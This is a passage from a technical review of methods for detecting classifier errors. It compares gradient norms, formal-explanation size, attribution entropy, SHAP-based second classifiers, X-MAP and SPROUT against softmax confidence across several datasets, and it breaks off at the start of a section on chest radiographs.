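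They add this to p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty already visible in the output. With two possible outcomes, the two terms overlap:

‖g‖² = p²(1 − p)² × (squared norm of the logit margin's gradient)

For whole answers, they first average the probabilities of the words or word fragments. They tested the scores on four models and two sets of questions, TriviaQA (factual questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

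| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared gradient norm alone | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

These are AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers. The gain was statistically significant on TruthfulQA (p = 0.018) but not on TriviaQA. The sum gives the two terms a fixed relative weight, although Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that the terms' relative scale is arbitrary. A weight fitted on held-out answers might therefore produce a larger gain.

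A fitted detector would probably have to be specific to one model, though. A classifier trained on these scores from three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth, and sometimes a larger gradient norm went with correct answers instead of wrong ones. The same experiment on image classifiers, with the margin and the gradient norm as inputs, would need only one extra backward pass per image, but no published study of GraN or GradTrust seems to include it.

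## Size and entropy of explanations on digits and traffic signs

Few of the detectors described so far have been compared directly with the softmax probability on ordinary errors. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for a different kind of score, the number of pixels in a formal explanation. They call their method VeriX+. The work later appeared at the AAAI conference as *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

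### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of pixels with a provable guarantee that the predicted class can't change if these pixels keep their values and every other pixel varies by at most a small amount ε. The guarantee covers every possible alteration within this bound, whereas ABC samples only some altered copies. The proof comes from a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample and can establish that none exists.

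The set must also be minimal, which means that freeing any one of its pixels, together with those already free, would allow the class to change. VeriX+ finds such a set in four steps:

1. Calculate how far each pixel on its own could lower the score of the predicted class, and sort the pixels from least to most influential.
2. Free the first pixel and ask the solver whether any change within ε could alter the predicted class.
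3. If the solver proves that none can, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it and add it to the explanation.
4. Do the same for each remaining pixel, keeping the earlier ones free or fixed.

To save time, VeriX+ tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the solver can't prove the whole batch irrelevant to the prediction. It also keeps a pixel in the explanation when the solver returns no answer, so an image that is hard for the solver gets a larger explanation.

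### A four-pixel example

Suppose a linear yes/no classifier has four pixels, and each free pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1. The pixels have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the margin, which is the difference between the two logits, so they can lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The class can't change as long as the free pixels' combined effect is smaller than the margin.

| Margin | Pixels that can vary | Largest combined drop | Explanation size |
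|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | all four | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | first three | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.35 | first two | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.15 | first | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | none | 0 | 4 |

An input near the decision boundary has a small margin, so most of its pixels have to stay fixed to preserve the prediction. In this classifier, explanation size is a coarser version of the margin and can't add information to it.

A neural network's sensitivity varies between inputs, so size may add information. Suppose the network is half as sensitive around a second image, and the drops are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. With a margin of 0.35, three pixels can vary and the explanation contains only one, compared with two in the table. Size therefore depends on both the margin and local sensitivity, as does the distance to the decision boundary. A detector could approximate this by dividing the margin by the total magnitude of the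 margin's gradient, which takes one backward pass and no solver.

The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the search tries to free pixels. If it tries the most influential pixel first, an input with a margin of 0.35 ends up with three fixed pixels instead of two. Both sets are minimal, because no single pixel in either can be freed. Finding the smallest possible set would usually take too long. On one traffic-sign network, sorting the pixels by the bounds in step 1 instead of by an older heuristic cut the average size from 529 pixels to 334 on the same images. A size threshold is therefore specific to one version of the search.

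*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) also links formal explanations to confidence, by extending them to guarantee a minimum score as well as the class. No explanation can guarantee a higher score than the input has, because the guarantee covers the input too. For a prediction with a logit of 3, the guaranteed probability can therefore be at most 0.953. Requiring a minimum score also reduces how much margin the input can lose. In the four-pixel classifier, an input with a margin of 0.35 that must keep at least 0.20 can lose only 0.15, so its explanation grows from two pixels to three.

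### Explanation size for right and wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues compared average explanation sizes on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. They used a small network and a second version of it trained on adversarial images, with 300 predictions for each table entry. The attacked digits came from running PGD against a different network.

| Network and images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
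|---|---|---|
| Normal network, ordinary digits | 177 | 399 |
| Normal network, attacked digits | 466 | 562 |
| Adversarially trained, ordinary digits | 128 | 311 |
| Adversarially trained, attacked digits | 299 | 536 |

Wrong predictions needed larger explanations than correct ones in every row. But for the normal network, correct predictions on attacked digits needed more pixels on average than wrong predictions on ordinary digits, so a size threshold chosen on ordinary digits would reject many attacked digits that the network had classified correctly.

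The averages leave out predictions that need no fixed pixels, which are the most useful cases for an error detector. In the adversarially trained network, 52.3% of correct predictions on ordinary digits needed no fixed pixels, compared with 2% of wrong ones. Counting these cases as zero pixels lowers the average from 128 to 61 for correct predictions and from 311 to 305 for wrong ones.

Those percentages also suggest a simpler detector, which accepts a prediction only if the solver can free every pixel at once. It would have an error AUROC of about 0.75 without computing any explanations. At the network's accuracy of 92.85%, it would accept about 49% of the predictions, and roughly 0.3% of those would be wrong. The 49% of predictions with the highest confidence might contain just as few errors, but Wu and colleagues don't report the error rate for that group.

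### Size against maximum confidence

To test ordinary errors directly, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correctly and 500 incorrectly classified images from each of two datasets, MNIST and the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB. They used only the ten most frequent of GTSRB's 43 classes to get more accurate networks. Following the procedure in Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), they plotted separate ROC curves for explanation size and maximum softmax probability.

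In the text, they give no AUROC for either score. They call the effect of size "competitive" on both datasets but don't claim that size was better. Their wording is stronger for unfamiliar inputs, which were cropped grey photographs and traffic signs fed to a digit classifier. Size had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98 on these, higher than confidence in both cases. But every prediction on those pictures is wrong, so the result is little evidence of how well size detects misread digits. The conference version keeps the test on unfamiliar inputs in the main text and moves the test on ordinary errors to an appendix.

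Explanation size is also related to confidence. In the 2023 poster *Verified Explanations of Misclassified and Adversarial Inputs*, Li plotted size against the logit of the predicted class for 100 correct and 100 wrong predictions on ordinary digits. The two were correlated, and both predicted errors. Wu and colleagues made a similar plot of size against maximum confidence for traffic signs, but they don't give a correlation coefficient in the text.

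Li found that attacked digits had larger explanations than ordinary ones even when the logits were similar. This suggests that size contains information about attacks that the logit lacks. However, the logit of the predicted class is a weak measure of confidence because it ignores the second-highest logit. An attacked digit may have the same top logit as an ordinary one but a much higher second logit, and then the margin between the two would already distinguish it from the ordinary digit. Size also did little to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones among the attacked digits. In the normal network, explanations averaged 525 pixels for correct predictions and 557 for wrong ones.

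### The missing confidence-only classifier

Wu and colleagues next trained small classifiers to predict from both confidence and size whether an image was misclassified. They used 700 of the 1,000 images for training and the other 300 for testing. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs. A support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between the two groups, reached 83% and 75%. Neural networks and decision trees gave similar results.

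They report no classifier that uses confidence alone, so the gain from size is unknown. They already had everything they needed to run the added-value test, but detecting a small gain would take more images, because with 300 test images each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

The form in which the classifiers receive confidence would also matter. Most maximum probabilities lay between 0.9 and 1, so Wu and colleagues used a logarithmic scale in some plots to spread them out. This crowding doesn't affect a ranking, but a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses raw probabilities can hardly distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999. Size runs into the hundreds, so unless both inputs are put on comparable scales, the distances between examples depend almost entirely on size. The paper doesn't mention rescaling. A fair confidence-only classifier should receive the logit margin, or the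 probability on a logarithmic scale.

The accuracies also come from test data in which about half of the predictions are wrong, whereas errors are much rarer in ordinary use. The normal network in the table of sizes had an accuracy of 93.76%, so it makes 624 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A detector that is right for 83% of the errors and 83% of the correct predictions would flag 518 errors and 1,594 correct predictions, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms. The detector might still be useful if reviewing a digit takes little effort, but an accuracy of 83% makes it look more precise than it would be.

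### Cost and network size

Explanation size takes by far the longest to compute of the scores covered so far, because it uses a solver. The table shows the average time per explanation with the batch search on a workstation with a 16-thread processor.

| Network | Test accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 93.76% | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 96.29% | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 85.93% | 150 |
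| GTSRB, convolutional | 90.32% | 251 |

At these speeds, 1,000 digits take about eight hours with the faster network, and 1,000 traffic signs take almost two days. The original method was even slower, averaging 175 seconds per digit and 854 seconds per traffic sign in *VeriX* (2022), although with different settings.

These networks are also tiny. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten units each and about 8,000 parameters, while standard image networks have millions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet scale to large modern models. Using small networks also affects the results, because a network that misreads 6% of digits makes many mistakes that a better one would avoid. Explanation size might be better or worse at ranking the harder errors that a better network would still make.

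### Entropy and sparsity as cheaper measures

A detector can measure how widely an explanation spreads without a solver by computing the entropy of an ordinary attribution, as described in the introduction. In symbols, with attributions a₁, a₂ and so on,

sᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ| and H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of features, which is loosely comparable to explanation size. This number is 2.6 for the shares in the introduction's example (0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1) and 4 for four equal shares.

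The Gini index measures the opposite property, sparsity, and is better known as a measure of income inequality. *H-Sets* (2026), a study of how image features interact, uses it to evaluate attributions. After sorting the d shares from smallest to largest, the index is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ s₍ₖ₎ × (d − k + 0.5)/d

The index is 0 when all features have equal shares and 0.45 when four features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If one feature has the entire share, the index is 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features. This is 0.75 for four features and almost 1 for a photograph.

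Neither measure shows the classifier's total score, as the loan example illustrated for entropy. If the base logit is 0, multiplying attributions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 by six raises the logit from 1.0 to 6.0 but leaves the shares unchanged.

In the four-pixel classifier, the gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for every input, so the entropy of the saliency map is always 1.28, while explanation size goes from 0 to 4 as the margin shrinks. Size detects errors partly because it measures closeness to the boundary. Entropy doesn't measure this unless the pattern of the attribution happens to vary with confidence, so it can detect errors only through that pattern.

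For image networks, the spatial pattern of an attribution map may be the only information it adds to the class score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in their convolutional network, a Grad-CAM map only spreads out across the image the evidence that the class score already summarises. They checked on radiographs that the gradient-based map matched a direct calculation from the same feature map and weights to within 0.00002, against a peak value of 31.25. Dividing such a map by its total therefore leaves only the location and concentration of the evidence. Their tests of location against anatomy come later.

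### Evidence that entropy predicts errors

Few studies seem to test entropy or sparsity as an error score, and the evidence is thin. Some studies describe scattered maps on wrong predictions without measuring how well the scatter ranks errors. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) trained two networks to sort brain scans into four classes, with a mean accuracy of about 96%. The saliency map concentrated on the tumour when a prediction was confident and correct, but tended to scatter across the scan or miss the tumour when the prediction was wrong.

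The same wrong predictions also had high output entropy, which the study already uses to decide which cases to pass to a doctor. The study doesn't test whether the maps also detect confident errors that this rule misses.

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017) describes networks that build each prediction from a dictionary of simple linear explanations, using attention weights to choose among them. For handwritten digits and film reviews, the paper plots histograms of the entropy of these weights, separately for correct and wrong predictions. It interprets high entropy as a sign that an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Confident, correct predictions on digits typically relied on a single explanation.

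That entropy measures how evenly the network uses its dictionary, so it isn't the entropy of an attribution over pixels. A histogram doesn't give an AUROC for detecting errors. Confident predictions tend to have low entropy, which suggests that the entropy carries some of the same information as the softmax probability.

In a test with vision transformers, *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, the entropy of an attention map did not reliably predict how hard an image was to classify. The test revealed each image to the network one region at a time, in an order guided by the map, and counted the steps until the classification was correct. Images whose maps had higher entropy needed slightly more steps, but some with low entropy needed many and some with high entropy only a few. All the images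 that never received the correct label had an entropy of at least 6.0, so low entropy may be somewhat reassuring, although this result comes from a task in which the network sees only part of the picture.

High entropy may not be the right warning sign. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025), a study of smart-home energy data, considers an attacker who wants to know which households were in a model's training set. The attacker looks for SHAP values with low entropy, assuming they come from memorised examples or outliers. A model usually predicts memorised examples well but is likely to get outliers wrong. If both have low entropy, a detector that treats concentrated attributions as safe would accept the outliers.

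Entropy can also depend on what the image shows. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), which measures sparsity with the Gini index, notes that most of an MNIST image is black. With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, so the attribution is spread over fewer pixels for a thin "1" than for an "8", whether or not the prediction is right. If the network misreads eights more often than ones, entropy will seem to detect errors when it is mostly distinguishing eights from ones, as spread did in the earlier example of cats and trucks.

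## SHAP values as input to a second classifier: bank alerts and spam filters

Banks use classifiers to flag suspicious transactions, and an analyst has to check each alert. Many of these alerts are false. Analysts can use SHAP values to decide which alerts to dismiss, so a program might be able to do the same. The classifier's errors here are ordinary mistakes, not the result of an attack. Each SHAP value belongs to a table column, such as the payment amount, rather than a pixel or a hidden neuron.

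Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues, from the University of Luxembourg and the bank BGL BNP Paribas, tested the idea in two papers from 2022. In *On the Suitability of SHAP Explanations for Refining Classifications*, they looked for differences between the SHAP values of true and false alarms, but left training a second classifier to future work. They trained one in the follow-up, *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations*.

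### Clusters and rules for false alarms

The first paper uses 29,200 transactions from the bank, with 10 features each, and three public datasets on incomes (Adult), home-equity credit (Heloc) and German loan applications. The classifier is a gradient boosting model, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Arslan and colleagues kept only the alarms, described each one first by its original features and then by its SHAP values, and ran a clustering algorithm that groups similar cases without using the labels. If false alarms formed their own clusters, a program could use those clusters to identify them.

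The table shows how well the clusters matched the division into true and false alarms. The measure is adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

| Dataset | Original features | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| Heloc | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| German loans | −0.010 | 0.030 |
| Bank transactions | 0.047 | −0.017 |

SHAP values did better on the public datasets and worse on the bank's own data, but every number is close to zero, so neither description usefully separates false alarms into clusters.

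A search for rules gave stronger results. A rule is a set of conditions on the features that picks out a subgroup of alarms, and its lift is the share of false alarms in that subgroup divided by their share among all alarms. If 20% of all alarms are false and 36% of those that match a rule are false, the lift is 1.8. Using SHAP values instead of the original features raised the highest lift among the top ten rules from 1.52 to 1.79 on Adult, from 1.27 to 1.52 on Heloc and from 5.84 to 42.4 on the German loans. On the bank's data it was 50.5 with either input, which is the maximum because only 2% of the bank's alarms were false and the subgroup contained only false alarms.

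However, lift does not depend on how many alarms a rule covers. A maximum of 42.4 means that 2.4% of the alarms were false, which is at most 23 cases in a dataset of 1,000 loans. A rule that matches one or two of them by luck can reach the maximum. Arslan and colleagues report p-values between 0.001 and 0.013 for the advantage of SHAP values in finding false alarms. These are probably too small because the tests seem to treat the top 10, top 20, top 50 and complete lists of rules as separate observations, although each list contains the one before it.

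### A second classifier for the alarms

The follow-up paper uses nine datasets. Two come from the bank, one with 29,200 records and 10 features (probably the same transactions as before) and one with 389,451 financial requests and 87 features. The method has three steps:

1. Train a gradient boosting classifier on the original features.
2. Compute the SHAP values of its predictions.
3. Train a small neural network on the SHAP values, and let it decide which of the first classifier's alarms to keep.

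For comparison, Arslan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the original features. The table gives the F1 score in percent, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the share of positive cases that raise an alarm).

| Dataset | First classifier alone | Plus network on original features | Plus network on SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 71.40 | 69.11 | 72.62 |
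| Bank marketing | 60.04 | 59.79 | 61.89 |
| Credit card fraud | 99.19 | 95.25 | 99.91 |
| Heloc | 72.56 | 72.59 | 72.47 |
| Lending Club loans | 52.93 | 52.57 | 53.03 |
| PaySim (simulated mobile payments) | 98.97 | 99.06 | 99.31 |
| ULB (simulated card fraud) | 52.44 | 52.47 | 52.60 |
| Bank's first dataset | 87.65 | 83.48 | 87.63 |
| Bank's second dataset | 90.38 | 78.82 | 91.61 |

The SHAP network has the highest score on seven of the nine datasets, and its average gain over the first classifier alone is 0.6 points. For scale, a classifier that catches 80 of 100 fraudulent transactions and raises 40 false alarms has an F1 of 72.7. Removing three of those false alarms without missing any more fraud would raise the F1 by one point, to 73.7.

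Across the nine datasets, the SHAP network was significantly better than the network on original features but not significantly better than the first classifier alone. Arslan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the "no" predictions, where the second step looks for missed cases. The average gain there was 0.7 points, and the SHAP network was significantly better than both alternatives. They suggest it did better because there are many more "no" predictions to learn from.

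Gains this small are hard to tell from noise. The first classifier scores 52.44 on ULB in the experiment on alarms and 51.95 in the one on "no" predictions. The second step doesn't affect this classifier, so the two scores should be equal, but they differ by more than the SHAP network gained on that dataset in either experiment. The comparison also favors the two-step method, because the paper reports the best score over a grid of nine thresholds per step, which gives 81 combinations for two steps and nine for one.

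### What the second step knew about the first

The networks in the second step received either the SHAP values or the original features. Arslan and colleagues don't list the first classifier's probability as an input to either network. The omission favours the SHAP network because completeness lets it recover the score by adding up its inputs, while the other network can't recover the score this way.

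This could explain most of the gap between the two networks. On the bank's second dataset, the network on original features scored 78.82, far below the 90.38 that the first classifier reached alone. Because that network made the first classifier's predictions worse, it is a poor baseline, and the SHAP network's 12.8-point lead over it is weak evidence that explanations are useful. Giving the first classifier's probability to both networks would have shown what the SHAP values add to it.

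The choice of learner may also have favoured SHAP values. Arslan and colleagues tried several kinds of model on the SHAP values and kept the neural network because it worked best. They note that gradient boosting is usually stronger on the original features of tabular data, but they didn't use it for the second step.

The column for the first classifier alone is a better baseline, because its F1 already includes the benefit of filtering alarms by confidence. If the classifier raises an alarm whenever the probability of fraud is at least 0.5, dismissing alarms with a probability below 0.7 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.7. The paper reports the classifier's F1 at its best threshold, and the SHAP network did not significantly improve on that F1 for false alarms.

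The results improved slightly for missed cases. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the SHAP values, because a second model of a different type can correct some of the first model's errors whatever its inputs are.

### From SHAP values to topic profiles

In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) detect wrong predictions by spam and phishing filters and compare their detector with the classifier's output probability. The filters receive each message as a row of 10,017 numbers: 7,000 for single words and short word sequences, 3,000 for longer phrases, and 17 for properties such as message length and the number of digits. A word's number is high if the word is frequent in that message and rare in others.

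X-MAP looks at which kinds of evidence a prediction rests on and compares the mix with that of correct predictions. It works as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP values of a message and split them by sign. Positive values are evidence for spam, and negative values, with the minus sign removed, are evidence for a legitimate message. Values of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1 become (0.8, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.3, 0).
2. For each sign, keep the 200 features with the highest rank. The rank is a feature's average contribution when it is active, multiplied by the square root of the share of messages in which it is active. The share counts as at least 5%.
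3. Sort these features into ten topics by non-negative matrix factorisation, explained below.
4. Add up the message's evidence within each topic and divide by the total, which gives a topic profile that sums to 1.
5. Measure how far the profile lies from the average profile of correct predictions of the same class.

For step 3, the evidence forms a matrix X with one row per message and one column per feature. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to X:

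X ≈ W × H

W contains the strength of each topic in each message, and H contains the weight of each feature in each topic. Features that tend to contribute in the same messages get large weights in the same topic. X-MAP assigns each feature to the topic where its weight in H is largest.

The distance in step 5 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a message profile p and a reference profile q, with a as the average of the two, it is

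JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pₘ ln(pₘ/aₘ) + ½ Σ qₘ ln(qₘ/aₘ)

where m runs over the topics. It is 0 for identical profiles and at most ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose there are only three topics, prizes, phone numbers and urgent requests, and correctly detected spam has an average profile of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A message with a profile of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.006. One with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a divergence of 0.28, so X-MAP would rate the second spam label as more likely to be wrong.

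Unlike the SHAP network for bank alerts, X-MAP can't recover the confidence score by addition, because step 4 divides by the total. The profile may still depend on confidence indirectly. If only one of the 200 features counts towards spam, its topic gets the entire share, and the message lies far from the average profile. Messages with so little evidence also tend to get a probability near the decision threshold.

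The SHAP values are also easy to replace for logistic regression, one of the three classifiers tested. Logistic regression is a single linear layer, so the last-layer identity applies. If the software treats the features as independent, as it usually does, each SHAP value on the logit scale is just its feature, shifted and rescaled. X-MAP could therefore build the same profiles from the original features and the classifier's weights.

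### X-MAP against the output probability

Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They used the UCI collection of text messages and a set of phishing emails, and held back half of each dataset for testing to have more errors to study. The detailed results are for the text messages.

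X-MAP has eight versions. One uses the topic profile as described, and the other seven first convert the topic shares into a measure of uncertainty. For example, the "aleatory" version uses the entropy among similar topics.

The rival detectors are DOCTOR, ODIN and REL-U (the relative uncertainty score of Dadalto and colleagues). All three use the class probabilities and gave identical results in a yes/no task, so they serve here as a single confidence baseline. The table shows the error AUROC, calculated separately for messages that the classifier labelled spam and legitimate. For X-MAP, each row shows the best result from its eight versions.

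| Classifier | Predicted label | X-MAP, best version | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | spam | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Logistic regression | legitimate | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Support vector machine | spam | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Support vector machine | legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naive Bayes | spam | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Naive Bayes | legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 0.98 AUROC" comes from the first row, the only one in which X-MAP performs best. In the other five, the classifier's own probability is the better detector, by up to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues concede that X-MAP does not outperform the probability-based detectors numerically. They argue that it is still useful because it can show an analyst which topics made a message look risky. They leave testing this with real analysts to future work.

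Choosing the best of eight versions after seeing the results further inflates X-MAP's score. The 0.976 comes from the aleatory version, while the plain topic profile reaches 0.941 on the same predictions, barely more than the output probability. On messages labelled legitimate, the aleatory version falls to 0.825 with logistic regression and 0.572 with the support vector machine.

The difference is largest when the detector must catch nearly all errors. To catch 95% of the errors among spam labels from logistic regression, the aleatory version has to reject 9% of the correct labels and the plain profile 40%. With the support vector machine, the best version of X-MAP rejects 24% of correct spam labels and the output probability 12%. With naive Bayes the figures are 45% and 15%. Among legitimate labels, X-MAP rejects at least 36% of the correct ones for logistic regression, 71% for the support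 vector machine and 81% for naive Bayes, compared with 22%, 34% and 48% for the output probability.

With every classifier, X-MAP detects errors better among spam labels than among legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that missed spam often lacks strong, coherent signs of spam, so its profile doesn't stand out much. With logistic regression and the plain profile, the average divergence is 0.205 for correct spam labels and 0.549 for wrong ones, compared with 0.054 for correct legitimate labels and 0.121 for wrong ones. For legitimate labels from the support vector machine, the averages are 0.106 for correct labels and 0.192 for wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8, which is below the ratio of at least two that Zhang and colleagues give in their summary.

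Data preparation may also have improved X-MAP's results on messages labelled spam. A language model wrote extra messages to balance the two classes, and most of these must be spam, since spam is the rarer class in the original collection. The average profile of correctly detected spam therefore reflects the language model's vocabulary to some degree, whereas people wrote most of the messages wrongly labelled spam. X-MAP might partly be detecting that difference, which would not exist in a real inbox. Separate results for the original messages would show whether it is.

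### The repair layer

Zhang and colleagues also use X-MAP as a "repair layer" after a confidence-based detector. The detector first rejects enough predictions to catch 95% of the errors. X-MAP then examines only the rejected messages and accepts those whose profile resembles that of correct predictions. The recovery rate is the share of wrongly rejected messages that X-MAP accepts, and the leakage rate is the share of rejected errors that it accepts.

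The table gives the results for the plain topic profile. The last row follows from the others because the first detector catches 95% of the errors and some of these leak.

| | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions rejected at first | 957 | 3,055 | 3,204 |
| Recovered by X-MAP | 903 (94%) | 2,631 (86%) | 3,038 (95%) |
| Errors rejected at first | 506 | 188 | 281 |
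| Leaked by X-MAP | 78 (15%) | 100 (53%) | 214 (76%) |
| Share of all errors still caught | 80% | 44% | 23% |

The repair works well with logistic regression, but with naive Bayes the combined detector lets through more than three quarters of all errors. Every version that recovers 97% or more uses naive Bayes and leaks at least 51% of the rejected errors, although the abstract mentions a recovery of "up to 97%" with moderate leakage.

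Zhang and colleagues subtract the leaked errors from the recovered messages and count the difference as "correct fixes", which gives 825 for logistic regression. This gives a phishing message that reaches a user no more weight than a harmless message that someone has to review. For logistic regression, the repair does more good than harm only if a leaked error is less than about 12 times as harmful as an unnecessary rejection.

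A user who can accept catching fewer errors could simply loosen the confidence threshold, which also recovers correct predictions and lets more errors through, but needs no SHAP values. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the AUROCs allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, and it uses the lower of each classifier's two AUROCs, which favours X-MAP. For logistic regression, a confidence threshold that still catches 80% of errors would wrongly reject about 300 correct predictions. X-MAP leaves only 54 rejected, so it appears to add information here. For the other two classifiers, the looser threshold would reject about 170 and 60 correct predictions, while X-MAP leaves 424 and 166 rejected, so the repair layer would do worse than the looser threshold.

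Other versions look better on the same estimate. The version based on REL-U recovers 87% of the wrongly rejected messages and leaks 21% with the support vector machine, and the one based on ODIN recovers 97% and leaks 51% with naive Bayes. Both would beat a looser threshold. But a user would have to know in advance which version suits the classifier. The REL-U version, for example, recovers only 19% with logistic regression and 13% with naive Bayes.

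### Second opinions without SHAP values

Other detectors for tabular data use additional classifiers' predictions on the same case. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, SPROUT, which combines nine kinds of uncertainty measure and uses no attributions. SPROUT needs the original classifier's predictions and some training data, but not access to that classifier's internal workings.

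Two of the nine are confidence scores, the maximum softmax probability and the softmax entropy. Four measure whether other models agree with the classifier or are uncertain. These models include a naive Bayes classifier, an XGBoost model, several mixed groups of classifiers, and a set of decision trees each trained on a different part of the data. The last three measure whether the feature values lie in their usual range, whether the classifier gives the same label to the most similar training cases, and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the input.

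A random forest takes all these numbers as input and outputs whether to reject the prediction. Its inputs have the same meaning for every task, so Khokhar and colleagues could train it on one group of datasets and use it on another. Their 31 tabular datasets covered network intrusions, attacks on biometric sensors, hardware failures and connected devices. They trained the forest on 26 of them, with nine classifiers each and more than 13 million predictions in total, and tested it on the other five. They repeated this with five different splits. Unlike the detectors for bank alerts and spam, SPROUT's forest doesn't need labelled predictions from the classifier it monitors.

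The most striking result is for logistic regression on SDN20, a dataset of network attacks. The classifier got 22.63% of its predictions wrong. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of all predictions, including every error, so only about one prediction in 10,000 was correct but rejected. SPROUT was less precise on UNSW-NB15, another intrusion dataset. With TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, it rejected about as many predictions as there were errors but missed a good part of the errors, so many of the rejected predictions must have been correct.

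SPROUT could hardly have been so accurate on SDN20 without a source of correct labels, most likely one of the other classifiers. If XGBoost labels nearly every case in SDN20 correctly, its disagreements with logistic regression mark the errors almost perfectly. But in that case, the user would be better off replacing logistic regression with XGBoost, which gives the right label instead of a rejection. SPROUT is more useful when the classifier is already as good as the models used to check it.

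The random forest's own statistics show how much it relied on each measure. The importances sum to 1:

| Kind of measure | Importance |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability and softmax entropy | 0.06 |
| Agreement with other classifiers | 0.87 |
| Everything else | 0.06 |

On tabular data, the random forest relied mostly on whether other models agree. Confidence might still work well alone, because a random forest divides importance among inputs that carry overlapping information. SPROUT makes classification about four times slower. Some of the groups of additional classifiers and the search for similar training cases need heavy computation, while the two confidence scores take negligible time.

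The network that Arslan and colleagues trained on SHAP values is also a second classifier, so its small gains on the bank data may come from adding a second opinion, like SPROUT's. Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT only with classifiers that reject nothing, so they don't show how much second opinions improve on confidence. On SDN20, the natural test would be to reject the 22.64% of predictions with the lowest maximum softmax probability and count the remaining errors.

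## Saliency maps and classifier errors in chest radiographs at three sites

The studies of bank alerts and spam filters didn't include the added-value test, but Chapagai and colleagues ran it for chest radiographs. Developers often show a heatmap beside each of a classifier's findings, assuming that a doctor will notice when the evidence lies in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues turned the heatmap into a number and measured whether it improved a confidence-based error detector, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at hospitals new to the classifier. They fixed their hypotheses and main measure before the analysis, so they couldn't pick the best of several versions afterwards.

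### Two networks and 303,768 decisions

The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The test images came from three sites.

| Site | Radiographs | Findings per radiograph | Decisions per network | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | 12 | 262,008 | text of radiology reports |
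| Stanford | 720 | 8 | 5,760 | consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists |
| Hanoi (two hospitals) | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 | consensus of 5 radiologists |

Each decision is a yes or no about one finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, in one radiograph. The classifier flags a finding (decides "yes") if its probability exceeds a threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues chose for each type of finding using NIH validation images. Warnings from an error detector are not called flags here. Flags were often false, including 64% of DenseNet-121's flags at NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi.

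At the new hospitals, the networks still ranked radiographs well, but their thresholds no longer suited the images. DenseNet-121's average AUROC for detecting the eight findings labelled at both NIH and Stanford was 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. But its sensitivity to oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, and to an enlarged heart from 41% to 14%. Each network therefore made a different mix of errors at each hospital, and a warning about individual decisions would have been most useful at the new hospitals.

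### Anatomical enrichment

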